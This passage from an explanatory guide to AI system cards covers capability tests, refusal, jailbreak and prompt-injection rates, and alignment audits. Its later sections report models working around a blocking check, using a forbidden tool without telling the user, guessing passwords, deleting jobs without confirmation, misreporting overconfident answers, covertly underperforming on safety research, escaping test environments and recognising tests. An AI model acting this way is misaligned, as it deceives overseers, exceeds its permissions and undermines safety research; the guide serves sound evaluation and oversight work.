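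The quoted passages don't include a score that would have crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but complains that "we need clarity on what kind of higher number" would have crossed it. A rule set in advance would make the result easier to interpret. For example, Anthropic could commit to treating a model as CB-2 if several teams without specialists scored at least 7 out of 10. Without such a rule, a reader can see that 3 is low but cannot tell whether 5 would have changed the verdict.

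### Hacking

Hacking tests have an advantage over biology tests, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Developers use two main kinds. In an exploit benchmark, the model gets a piece of software and tries to write an exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw in the software to take control. In a cyber range, the model attacks a whole simulated network.

Anthropic gives these results for three exploit tests, all with the safeguards off:

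| Result | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full exploits of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, out of 410 runs (ExploitBench) | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Full exploits of flaws in Firefox, out of 250 runs | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Open-source targets with at least a crash (OSS-Fuzz) | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source targets with a complete takeover (OSS-Fuzz) | 0 | 4 | 13 |

The last two rows come from the same test and show why partial scores are useful. Opus 5 is about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but worse at turning them into complete attacks. The samples are much larger than in biology. On Firefox, the Wilson intervals are about 46% to 59% for Opus 5 and 84% to 92% for Mythos 5, so the difference is clear. These intervals are somewhat too narrow because Anthropic ran the model five times from each of 50 starting points.

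What a success means depends on the test conditions. In the Firefox test, Anthropic removed the browser's process sandbox, which limits what an attacker can do after breaking in. A success there is only part of an attack, because an attacker would still have to get past the sandbox to harm an ordinary user. ExploitBench is closer to real conditions because it keeps the engine's main defenses on.

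Grading can be unreliable even when a program confirms that an attack worked. In ExploitGym, a benchmark of 869 real flaws, a model sometimes breaks in through a different flaw from the one it was given, so an AI judge decides whether the attack used the right one. Anthropic had each tested model judge its own attacks. The judging method has been checked against experts' reviews, but comparisons between models could still be skewed if some judge more leniently than others.

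The UK AI Security Institute tested Opus 5 on three ranges. On "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, the model completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. "Doing Life" is a similar network with basic defenses such as antivirus software on every machine. No model had completed it, but Opus 5 got the furthest, reaching step 22 of 23. On "Cooling Tower", a simulated industrial control system, it captured at most three of five flags. Only Mythos Preview has completed that range, in 3 of 10 attempts.

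The institute concluded that Opus 5 can attack small company networks with weak security once it has access. The test networks have no active defenders, so nobody responds when the system detects the attack. The model also receives a starting point and a goal. A reader can therefore learn little from the results about attacks on well-defended organizations, or about whether the model could gain access on its own.

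The choice of tasks probably explains much of why the institute rated Opus 5 level with Mythos 5 while Anthropic ranked it lower. The ranges contain common security weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, and the main challenge is to link many steps. The exploit tests require deep work on a single flaw. The ranges are therefore more relevant to attacks on poorly secured businesses, and the exploit tests to new attacks on widely used software.

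Results in both kinds of test depend heavily on elicitation. In UK AI Security Institute tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. When the institute tested Opus 5, it allowed 100 million tokens per attempt and expected that more would improve performance further. A statement that a model "did not solve" a range therefore applies only to the budget tested. Even a simple prompt can help. On ExploitBench, Anthropic told the model to keep trying whenever it stopped early, and the model's average rose from 9.62 to 10.14 of 16 possible steps.

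Small samples matter here too, because an attacker may need to succeed only once. If a model succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, the 95% interval for its true success rate runs from about 49% to 94%. If it fails all 10, the interval still reaches about 28%.

No particular score on these tests determines Anthropic's verdict. Anthropic left Mythos 5.1 in Tier 1 of its compliance framework partly because it had not yet seen the new offensive methods that Tier 2 requires. How new a method must be is a matter of judgment.

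### AI research

Developers test whether models can do AI research because automated research could make AI progress too fast for companies and governments to manage. Under Anthropic's policy, a model can cross the threshold by replacing all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It can also cross the threshold through a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress that is probably due to automated research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its own pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

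One of the two conditions can hold without the other. A company might double its pace with AI while still needing its senior researchers to choose what to work on. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines the February 2026 risk report, criticizes Anthropic's argument for overlooking large acceleration before full automation. Anthropic assesses acceleration separately in the July card.

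Anthropic used to rely on research tasks that it considered easier than real research. If a model failed them, Anthropic could conclude that it was not ready to speed up research significantly. This stopped working when models began to pass. In one task, the model makes code run faster, and a 300-fold speedup corresponds to about 40 hours of human effort. Opus 5 achieved a 449-fold speedup. This result shows that the model is very good at a task with a clear measure of success, but it doesn't show whether the model can choose a promising research question.

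Opus 5 missed the two cut-offs on a compiler task and a forecasting task. It passed 80.91% of the complex compiler tests, but needed 90%. Its forecasting error was 5.68, but needed to be below 5.3. The forecasting result is weak evidence of a capability limit, because the older Opus 4.7 passed with an error of 4.78.

METR (2026) had the same problem with Mythos 5. It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. It judged that the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate projects lasting several weeks, based on other evidence such as trends from earlier models and poor choices it made in a more open-ended task.

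For Mythos 5.1, METR chose tasks that depend more on judgment. The model did very well in a contest to train a small language model quickly, but performed below expert level at writing an open-ended research report and judging conceptual arguments. METR also suspected that training might have targeted tasks similar to the contest. METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still considered full automation unlikely.

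Anthropic has replaced its old tasks with three main kinds of internal evidence: how staff experience the model, how well it solves real problems from the company's past, and how much AI speeds up the company overall. All three are closer to the actual threat than the old tasks were, but much harder for outsiders to check.

The 85% mark on CoBench, the test based on past problems, is useful because a lower score is evidence that a model cannot replace Anthropic's researchers. Reaching 85% would not prove that it can, since Anthropic thinks a model able to replace them might score much higher. The test's ranking of recent models is less convincing, because staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work than Opus 5 even though it scored slightly lower. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 may have stopped its investigations too early. If so, better elicitation would raise its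 score, though Anthropic doubts that stopping early lowered it much.

The overall speedup is the hardest to measure. In a survey for the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic's technical staff estimated on average that the model made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, but Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below a factor of two. Both estimates can be true, since faster coding does not make a long training run finish sooner. But METR suspected that the staff had overestimated their gains, and in its review of the February report it cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

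The measures could also miss a real speedup. Anthropic acknowledges that they lag, so they would not easily show a very recent change. In its August risk report, Anthropic noted early signs of possible acceleration and was less confident in its assessment than before. It also keeps many of the measures secret.

By November the question was close. According to Mowshowitz, METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. With an estimate that close to a factor of two, whether the threshold was crossed depends on how Anthropic interprets "sustained" and how it separates the effect of AI from other causes, such as more computing power. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic should have treated the threshold as crossed.

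### Do the reports support the conclusions?

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked companies' safety practices on the website AI Lab Watch, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a critique of reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. He mainly complained that the companies usually did not explain why their results meant a model was safe, even though the models often seemed to perform well on the dangerous-capability tests. He also argued that the companies underestimated their models' capabilities because of poor elicitation, and that they published too little for outsiders to tell by how much.

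Anthropic's 2026 cards partly address the main complaint. In biology, they now explain why a model with high scores still falls short, and name the weaknesses Anthropic considers decisive. A reader can disagree with a specific argument, for example by pointing out that better harnesses partly fix those weaknesses. But much of the evidence consists of Anthropic's summaries of what testers reported.

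The cards now often give the time limit, token budget and number of attempts used for elicitation, but they less often show how a score changes as the budget grows. Anthropic ran the RNA test with a small and a larger budget, but with the larger one it also gave the models graded reports from earlier attempts. A reader therefore cannot tell how much of any difference came from the extra budget. Repeating the test at three or four budgets, with everything else unchanged, would show the budget's effect and whether scores were still rising at the largest.

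The cards are weakest at explaining which result would change the verdict. The 85% mark for CoBench is an exception, but it can only count against one of the two ways to cross the AI research threshold. In biology, Opus 5 passed both cut-offs relevant to CB-2 without crossing the threshold, so a reader can't tell from those cut-offs where the threshold lies.

A conclusion can be right even if the published evidence doesn't establish it, so readers should judge the conclusion and the evidence separately. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, which covered Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk from the model was very low. But METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key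 field.

Anthropic relies on overall judgment partly because the old tests no longer distinguish models close to a threshold from those far below it. Short automated tests can also miss general improvements that make a whole research project more productive, and Anthropic says even experienced researchers struggle to get the most out of a model. Anthropic changed its policy accordingly in February 2026, moving away from yes-or-no thresholds and toward assessments of overall risk, according to *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of part of the Mythos Preview card.

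Judgment also lets a company act before it is sure. Anthropic restricted access to some biology research capabilities in Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 more tightly than in weaker models, although it judged both models to be below CB-2. A company that waited for a model to cross a fixed threshold might have added those protections too late.

The drawback is that small improvements may never force a decision, because each new model scores only a little higher than the last and the company can conclude each time that the change is not enough. Mowshowitz thinks this approach has mostly led to good decisions. But he expects someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and he is not convinced that Anthropic's tests would reveal it in advance.

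## How to read tests of refusals, jailbreaks and prompt injection

Tests of dangerous capabilities mostly measure what a model could do for someone who had got past its safeguards. Other tests measure how well those safeguards hold, and how often they get in the way of ordinary users. Most cards give four measures:

- the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely
- the share of harmless requests that it refuses (the over-refusal rate)
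- resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals
- resistance to prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email

The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection, because someone else has planted the text.

All four measures are percentages, so they look easy to compare. But each depends on who wrote the prompts, how the developer graded the answers, and whether it tested the bare model or the product with its classifiers. Anthropic, in the Opus 5 card, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describe quite different conditions:

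| Test | Author of the prompts | Basis for the grade | Version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5: simulated conversations | Policy experts describe a user, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes the user's messages | A separate rubric for each subject | Bare model, and model with Claude.ai's standing instructions |
| GPT-6 Astra: difficult requests | Hard cases typical of those in real use | Whether the answer or action breaks OpenAI's policies | Bare model |
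| GPT-6 Astra: fixed jailbreaks | AI attackers told to beat earlier GPT models | Whether the model refuses to give unsafe help | Bare model |
| Opus 5: injections in a web browser | Professional testers | A program checks whether the attack worked | Bare model, and product with its strongest safeguards |

The grader is often another AI model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes a refusal test in which a separate model classifies Grok's response as help or refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Sensitive Conversations* also mentions grading by language models. These models make mistakes, so a difference of a fraction of a percentage point may come from grading errors.

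### Harmful requests and harmless ones

Anthropic tested Opus 5 with single harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model passes on a harmful request if its answer doesn't help with the harm, so it can pass by refusing or by redirecting the user.

| Model | Harmful requests handled safely: bare model | On Claude.ai | Harmless requests refused: bare model | On Claude.ai |
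|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 98.79% | 0.35% | 0.55% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 98.51% | 0.01% | 0.49% |

On Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer app, the model also gets a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the developer.

Anthropic acknowledges that the bare Opus 5 did slightly worse on harmful requests than recent models. The share of unsafe answers rose from 2.54% for Opus 4.8 to 3.66% for Opus 5, a relative increase of 44%. The margins of error are below 0.2 percentage points, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance. Anthropic attributes it mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that gave too much practical detail. In the card's executive summary, however, Anthropic mentions only that Opus 5 "maintained high harmless response rates".

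A model that refused everything would score 100% on harmful requests, so the refusal rate on harmful requests needs to be read with the rate on harmless ones. Opus 5 gave more unsafe answers than Opus 4.8 but refused fewer harmless requests. The system prompt cuts unsafe answers to 1.46% but raises refusals of harmless requests about fivefold. In a test of Anthropic's coding agent, Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of malicious requests and Opus 5 refused 89.00%, but Sonnet 5 completed 91.55% of the legitimate security tasks, compared with 99.82% for Opus 5.

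The over-refusal rates leave out requests that a classifier blocks. Fable 5's rate of 0.01% therefore doesn't include blocks by its extra classifiers, and a biologist who uses the model may have harmless requests blocked far more often than that.

Longer conversations are harder to handle safely than single requests. On suicide and self-harm, Opus 5 without a system prompt handled 99.28% of single risky requests safely, but it behaved appropriately throughout only 69% of simulated conversations. Adding the system prompt raised the conversation score to 90%. Length alone doesn't explain the gap between the two tests, because the conversation test also has stricter grading, in which one poor answer fails the whole conversation.

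OpenAI built its main test of harmful requests around cases that its existing models handled badly. It warns that the error rates do not represent average use, and they are not comparable with Anthropic's. Tests can also differ in how much reasoning the model does. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* says the company ran safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, to match most everyday use, and capability tests at the highest.

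Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* model card gives only the change from the previous model on each automated test. The text safety score, where lower is better, rose by 1.17 percentage points, yet Google writes that the new model "performs similarly" to the old one. A reader can't check this without the starting rate. A rise from 20% to 21.17% would be minor, but a rise from 1% to 2.17% would more than double the failure rate.

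Google sometimes also says how severe the failures are. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* labels a 0.10% rise on the same test "non-egregious". The label is useful, but it depends on Google's own reading of the failures.

### Jailbreaks and attackers who adapt

The simplest jailbreak test uses a fixed set of prompts. This makes a model look more resistant than it is, because a real attacker can try something else after a refusal. Developers also train new models to resist known attacks, so an old set gets easier over time even if attackers are improving.

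Fixed prompt sets can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI had AI attackers write prompts to beat its earlier models, and says it therefore expected those models to score lower than Astra. In its post before the launch, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its jailbreak tests for hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI collected the hacking prompts the same way, part of the gap comes from the choice of prompts.

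OpenAI took two steps to make it harder for a model to pass its tests just because it had trained on similar attacks. Half the prompts in each fixed set came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. OpenAI also ran a test in which attackers respond to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of the *n* attempts allowed. Astra did better than earlier models on this test as well, which is stronger evidence of progress than its score on fixed prompts.

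OpenAI ran these jailbreak tests on the bare model, whereas Anthropic tested Opus 5's hacking safeguards with its classifiers on. An AI attacker could call Opus 5 up to 400 times per task, and a program checked whether the attacker had achieved its goal. Anthropic describes the success rate as very low and similar to Fable 5's.

Among outside testers, Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, with prompts that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely on other tasks. The security company 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none. An automated attacker from Gray Swan also failed on every task, with 150 attempts at each. Trajectory Labs' success shows that a failed automated attack is limited evidence about what a skilled person could do.

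### Prompt injection

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, with attacks that people devised in public contests. In Anthropic's July results, an attacker had a 2.0% chance of succeeding against Opus 5 within 15 attempts. OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra. The companies used different versions of the benchmark, so these figures don't show that Astra is four times as easy to hijack.

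GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's results, which used 1,130 attacks, and 27.0% in OpenAI's, which used 1,810. The safeguards also differed. Anthropic tested Claude without extra safeguards and other companies' models as released to the public, while OpenAI's result for Astra is from a version with safeguards on.

OpenAI also tested Astra with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. Resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the improvement over Sol was only about threefold. The two tests count success differently, but one would expect a larger gain on GPT-Red because OpenAI also uses it in training.

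An adaptive attacker may not have been adapted to the model being tested. For the July coding test, Gray Swan optimized its attacker against earlier models and then used it on Opus 5. Its low success rate may therefore understate the risk, and the stronger attacker in September succeeded far more often. Adaptive tests can also be harsher than real life because, as Anthropic points out, repeated attempts make a real attacker easier to detect.

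Classifiers and other product safeguards can make a large difference. Anthropic had professional testers attack its models in a web browser, with and without "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards. The share of attempts that succeeded, with thinking on, was:

| Model | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% |
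| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |

A more capable model is not always harder to hijack, as the results for Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 show. The product in the test, Claude Cowork, always has a filter for hidden instructions, and auto mode adds a second classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic left out the setup with only the filter, so neither column describes people who use Cowork without auto mode.

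### Gray Swan's tracker

Each company chooses its own prompts and conditions, so comparisons between companies are more reliable on a common test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* provides some common tests. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks, run them on new models and publish the results. They keep the test items private so that the items stay out of training data.

Two of the benchmarks cover jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons, and each has results for 54 models. For chemical weapons, a single attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon, both of which Gray Swan tested in November 2026. For biological weapons, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. Google usually reports only changes from its previous model, so readers could not see such a difference between companies from its results.

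The tracker is independent of any one release, but Gray Swan, which runs it, also does paid testing for developers, including Anthropic. The results depend on which attacks Gray Swan chooses, so the ranking of models is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

Results can also go out of date quickly. *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, by the biosecurity group SecureBio, describes a second refusal tracker, on which models' scores change from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers keep modifying their safeguards. A card published on release day may therefore no longer match the product.

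### How a small break rate grows

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, *k* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Applied to Gray Swan's rates, the formula gives:

| Model and subject | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
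|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, chemical | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, biological | 2.9% | 25% | 77% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, chemical | 5.7% | 44% | 95% |
| Gemini 4 Neon, biological | 6.2% | 47% | 96% |

Repeated attempts on the same model are not fully independent. They run into the same strengths and weaknesses, so an attack that has failed ten times will often fail again. VentureBeat reported an example from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a graphical interface, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If attempts were independent, at least one success would be almost certain within 25 attempts. After 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

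In Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and 0.54% of the attempts succeeded. All of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, the attacker would have broken about nine scenarios.

The average overstates the risk from an attacker who can't choose the scenario and greatly understates the risk from one who finds the weak scenario. At 7.5% per attempt, the second attacker would have about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts.

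Attackers who learn from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts, while a developer that detects and bans them can stop them early. The results for 50 attempts are best read as a warning that a low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk over many attempts.

### When no attack succeeds

A test with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate but doesn't prove that it is zero. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. This limit is the failure rate *p* at which *n* trials would still produce no failures 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For small *p*, this gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

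Anthropic tested Opus 5 with 300 election-related requests that broke its rules, and the model gave no harmful answers. That puts the upper limit on its rate of harmful answers at about 1% for requests like those in the test. When a simulated user pushed harder step by step over a conversation, Opus 5 behaved appropriately only 91% of the time.

The browser test with auto mode had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios, or 1,290 in total, and none succeeded against Opus 5. If the attempts are independent, the upper limit on the success rate is about 0.23%. But ten attempts in one scenario are likely to be similar, so a cautious reader would count scenarios instead and get a limit of about 2.3%. Opus 4.8 had one success against it in the same test, a difference too small to show that Opus 5 is safer with auto mode on.

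On child safety, Anthropic reports that Opus 5 handled 100% of harmful single requests safely. It doesn't give the number of requests alongside the result, so a reader can't work out how high the true failure rate could be.

### Percentages without a denominator

When a developer gives a count, readers need to know what the developer counted. In Gray Swan's public contest in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Each attempt was a single message, so the success rate per conversation could be much higher. Only 1,179 participants broke a model, which suggests that skill and persistence varied widely.

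Mental health tests have the same problem. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that are safe, while Anthropic reports the share of conversations that are appropriate throughout. If 97% of messages were safe and failures were independent, about 74% of ten-message conversations would have no unsafe messages.

Sometimes a developer reports a rate without the total number of outputs it checked. While monitoring its staff's use of Opus 5, Anthropic found that the model sometimes tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions on its own initiative. It says this happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model), but doesn't say how many completions it monitored. If it monitored a million, there were fewer than 100 cases, but if it monitored a billion, there could have been almost 100,000.

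The share of tasks affected could also be much larger than 0.01%, because an agent may produce hundreds of completions in one task. If a typical task took 100 completions and each case occurred in a different task, the behavior could have occurred in up to 1% of tasks. To judge how common the behavior was, a reader would need the number of cases, the number of tasks and an estimate of how many cases the monitoring missed.

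## How to read an alignment assessment

An alignment assessment, unlike a jailbreak test, also covers harmful things a model does without being asked, such as deceiving people or exceeding its authority. When a model does these things, it is often because they help it finish a task.

Good behavior is harder to demonstrate than a capability. A single working attack proves that a model can hack, but a model that behaves well in every test might still sabotage its developer in a situation that nobody tested. A model may also recognize that it is being tested, and if it had harmful aims, it would have a reason to behave well during the test.

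To reach the risk verdict in a card, Anthropic considers both whether the model seems inclined to take dangerous actions and whether the company's monitoring would catch them. Its concern is that a model that people rely on heavily, that has access to sensitive systems, and that can act on its own and hide what it does could take actions that make a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic also tests how well models could evade oversight, and found Opus 5 more capable of this than Opus 4.8 but less capable than Mythos Preview.

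### The automated behavioral audit

Most of the scores in the alignment part come from the automated behavioral audit. For Opus 5, Anthropic wrote about 1,600 scenario descriptions, mostly by hand, and ran each one twice. In each session, an investigator model plays the user, writes the standing instructions and simulates tool results. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript on several dozen traits, such as deceiving the user or skipping a required approval.

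Some sessions are more realistic. The investigator can give the model real tools on an isolated computer, along with copies of Anthropic's internal code. Another 163 scenarios begin with real work sessions that offered an especially good opportunity to act against Anthropic or its safety research.

Anthropic called Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on this audit, where it scored better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most traits. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models in this way. The judge scores every transcript on every trait, so a conversation about personal finance also gets a score for political propaganda. The averages therefore depend heavily on the mix of scenarios, and a low number doesn't mean the behavior is rare in real use.

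A clean audit makes it unlikely that a model often misbehaves in situations like those on the list, but it can't rule out rare failures. A model that behaved well in all 163 scenarios based on real work could still fail in almost 2% of such situations, by the 3/*n* rule. The audit also gives no information about kinds of situations that nobody thought to include.

Averages can hide serious individual failures. In one session, Opus 5 received a reminder that it needed the user's explicit confirmation, in the current turn, before deleting anything. The model quoted the reminder in its reasoning, treated an earlier request to "clean up the batch" as sufficient, and deleted 120 jobs. Opus 5 ignored explicit constraints slightly more often than Mythos 5, and this was one of the few traits on which it did worse.

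The product can also behave differently from the model alone. A classifier routes some requests to Opus 4.8, which is less aligned than Opus 5, so the full product did slightly worse than Opus 5 alone on some traits. Anthropic still considers the product safer, because Opus 4.8 is less capable of helping with serious harm.

Anthropic adds narrower tests to the audit, and a test's name can suggest that it measures more than it does. The July test called "overconfidence" checks whether the model looks up the syntax of an unfamiliar command before running something that could change a system. Opus 5 got almost the maximum score, yet both staff and outside pilot users complained that it was overconfident.

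### Monitoring inside the company

Before release, Anthropic's staff used Opus 5 for their own work, and an automated system checked the transcripts afterwards. These transcripts are valuable evidence because most of the work was real, so it gave the model fewer signs that it was being tested.

Attempts to get around restrictions were rare, but Anthropic describes several. When an automatic check wrongly blocked a code change by an early snapshot, the model ran the check itself, found which part of the change had triggered it, and worked around the check. A near-final version was told not to fetch web pages with a command-line tool. It argued in its reasoning that the rule did not apply, used the tool anyway, and did not tell the user. An early snapshot that lost its login to a service tried to get back in by guessing common passwords.

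Anthropic found no sandbagging, openly malicious actions or long-term deception in this traffic. That makes it unlikely that Opus 5 often did such things recognizably in the work the system covers. A clean result is much weaker evidence about behavior the monitor could misclassify, and it is no evidence about work outside the system. Both weaknesses mattered in the incidents Anthropic disclosed soon after the card came out.

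### Review of training data

Much of a model's training is reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. This produces far more transcripts than pilot use does. For Opus 5, Anthropic used Opus 4.8 to summarize about 1.5 million attempts from the final phase of training. Claude models read about 400 of those attempts in full, and a person checked the noteworthy claims.

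The clearest problem was again overconfidence. In one visual puzzle about folding a cube, the model guessed "B" because the puzzle looked familiar. It then told the user that only one option kept the diagonals consistent, as if it had checked. Anthropic found no clear evidence that the model was pursuing unexpected goals of its own.

A clean review can rule out bad habits that are common and visible during training, but it relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which training can make less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), for example, describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, which would have looked like a large improvement to a reviewer who checked only the reasoning. But the share of shortcuts that it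 took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anthropic disclosed in its card for Mythos 5 that similar technical mistakes had affected the model's reasoning in this way during a small fraction of training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes wider problems. In April, the company stopped changing its training tasks for about a month to repair the system behind them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use, for reasons ranging from misconfiguration to rewards that a model could get by cheating. Human reviewers had dismissed some warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms.

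To find out how flawed training tasks affect a model, Anthropic trained one on 80 sets of tasks that allowed cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organizations' systems. It was also willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the cybersecurity simulations. The experiment is a good reason to look for a description of training problems in a model's card, even when the model did well in its behavioral tests.

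### Analysis of the model's internals

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works. Anthropic uses a natural language autoencoder to translate activations into short English descriptions, which can reveal considerations that the model leaves out of its written reasoning.

In one task, Opus 5 audited expenses and noticed that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and note the overlap. At the same point, the tool produced the description "maybe the grader is lenient", although nobody had mentioned a grader. The final answer gave the double-counted total and did not mention the overlap.

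A finding like this is useful because it shows that the written reasoning may be incomplete. Finding nothing would rule out very little, because Anthropic mostly used the tool on transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, and the activations came from an early snapshot. The translations are also uncertain, so they are more useful as leads for further tests than as proof of what a model intended.

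### Sandbagging

A model can look less dangerous than it is by deliberately doing badly in a test of hacking or biology, which is called sandbagging. To check Opus 5 for this, Anthropic had a model review 850 transcripts from tests of dangerous capabilities. The reviewing model flagged 18 as at least slightly strange. In 16 of them, Opus 5 had found a way to get more points but decided that using it would be cheating. The other two contained odd decisions in the DNA screening test. Anthropic concluded that sandbagging had not affected the results.

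This kind of check can catch a model that discusses holding back. It is less likely to catch one that does poor work on purpose without saying so, because deliberate failure can look like ordinary failure in a transcript.

OpenAI described a problem of the second kind in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026). Staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

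OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this behavior. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. It was associated with the model's ethical doubts. OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Secretly doing worse is more harmful than refusing, because researchers might wrongly conclude that a safety method doesn't work.

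Matched tasks are a good way to look for hidden underperformance because the comparison doesn't depend on what the model writes about its motives. A clean result makes a large gap unlikely for the tasks and descriptions the developer tried. A reader can check whether a card reports such a comparison or only a review of transcripts.

Counts of open refusals can be hard to compare. According to Anthropic's July card, the UK AI Security Institute found that Opus 5 partly refused to help with safety research in 11.1% of cases, compared with 7.7% for the older Mythos Preview. But in Anthropic's June card, the institute's figure for Mythos Preview was 14.6%. Opus 5 therefore looks worse than Mythos Preview by the July figure and better by the June one, and the institute's published results don't explain the change.

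### Evaluation awareness

A model's behavior in a test reliably predicts its behavior in real use only if it behaves the same way in both. Developers therefore check for evaluation awareness, which is whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, but different measures of it can disagree.

In its audit, Anthropic found that Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test less often than recent models did. Anthropic doesn't know why. The model may have suspected tests less often, or only written about its suspicions less often. The UK institute's results suggest the opposite trend. Opus 5 mentioned testing in 9.8% of the runs where the institute hadn't prompted it to sabotage anything, whereas the institute reported in June that Mythos 5 never did. The institute does not compare the two figures directly, and the tests may have changed since June.

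A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. The institute showed models pairs of real data and synthetic copies and asked them to tell which was real. Opus 5 was right 95% of the time, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 72% for Opus 4.7. Guessing would be right half the time. The institute therefore could not be confident that a model that behaved well in its tests would also behave well in real use.

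A model that rarely mentions testing may still recognize that it is being tested. Evaluators can learn more by reducing this awareness and checking whether the model's behavior changes. Anthropic tried this with Mythos 5 by altering its activations, and found no dramatic difference. This makes it less likely that the model was hiding extreme misbehavior in the situations Anthropic tested.

In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI also reported more evaluation awareness in the newer model, according to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). If the newer model recognized more of the tests as tests, similar scores are weaker evidence that it behaves equally well outside them.

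### When the summary is milder than the findings

The UK institute's most worrying result for Mythos 5 came from a test that started the model partway through an AI research task. The testers had written the earlier steps so that the model appeared to have already begun sabotaging safety research. They then measured how often it continued the sabotage.

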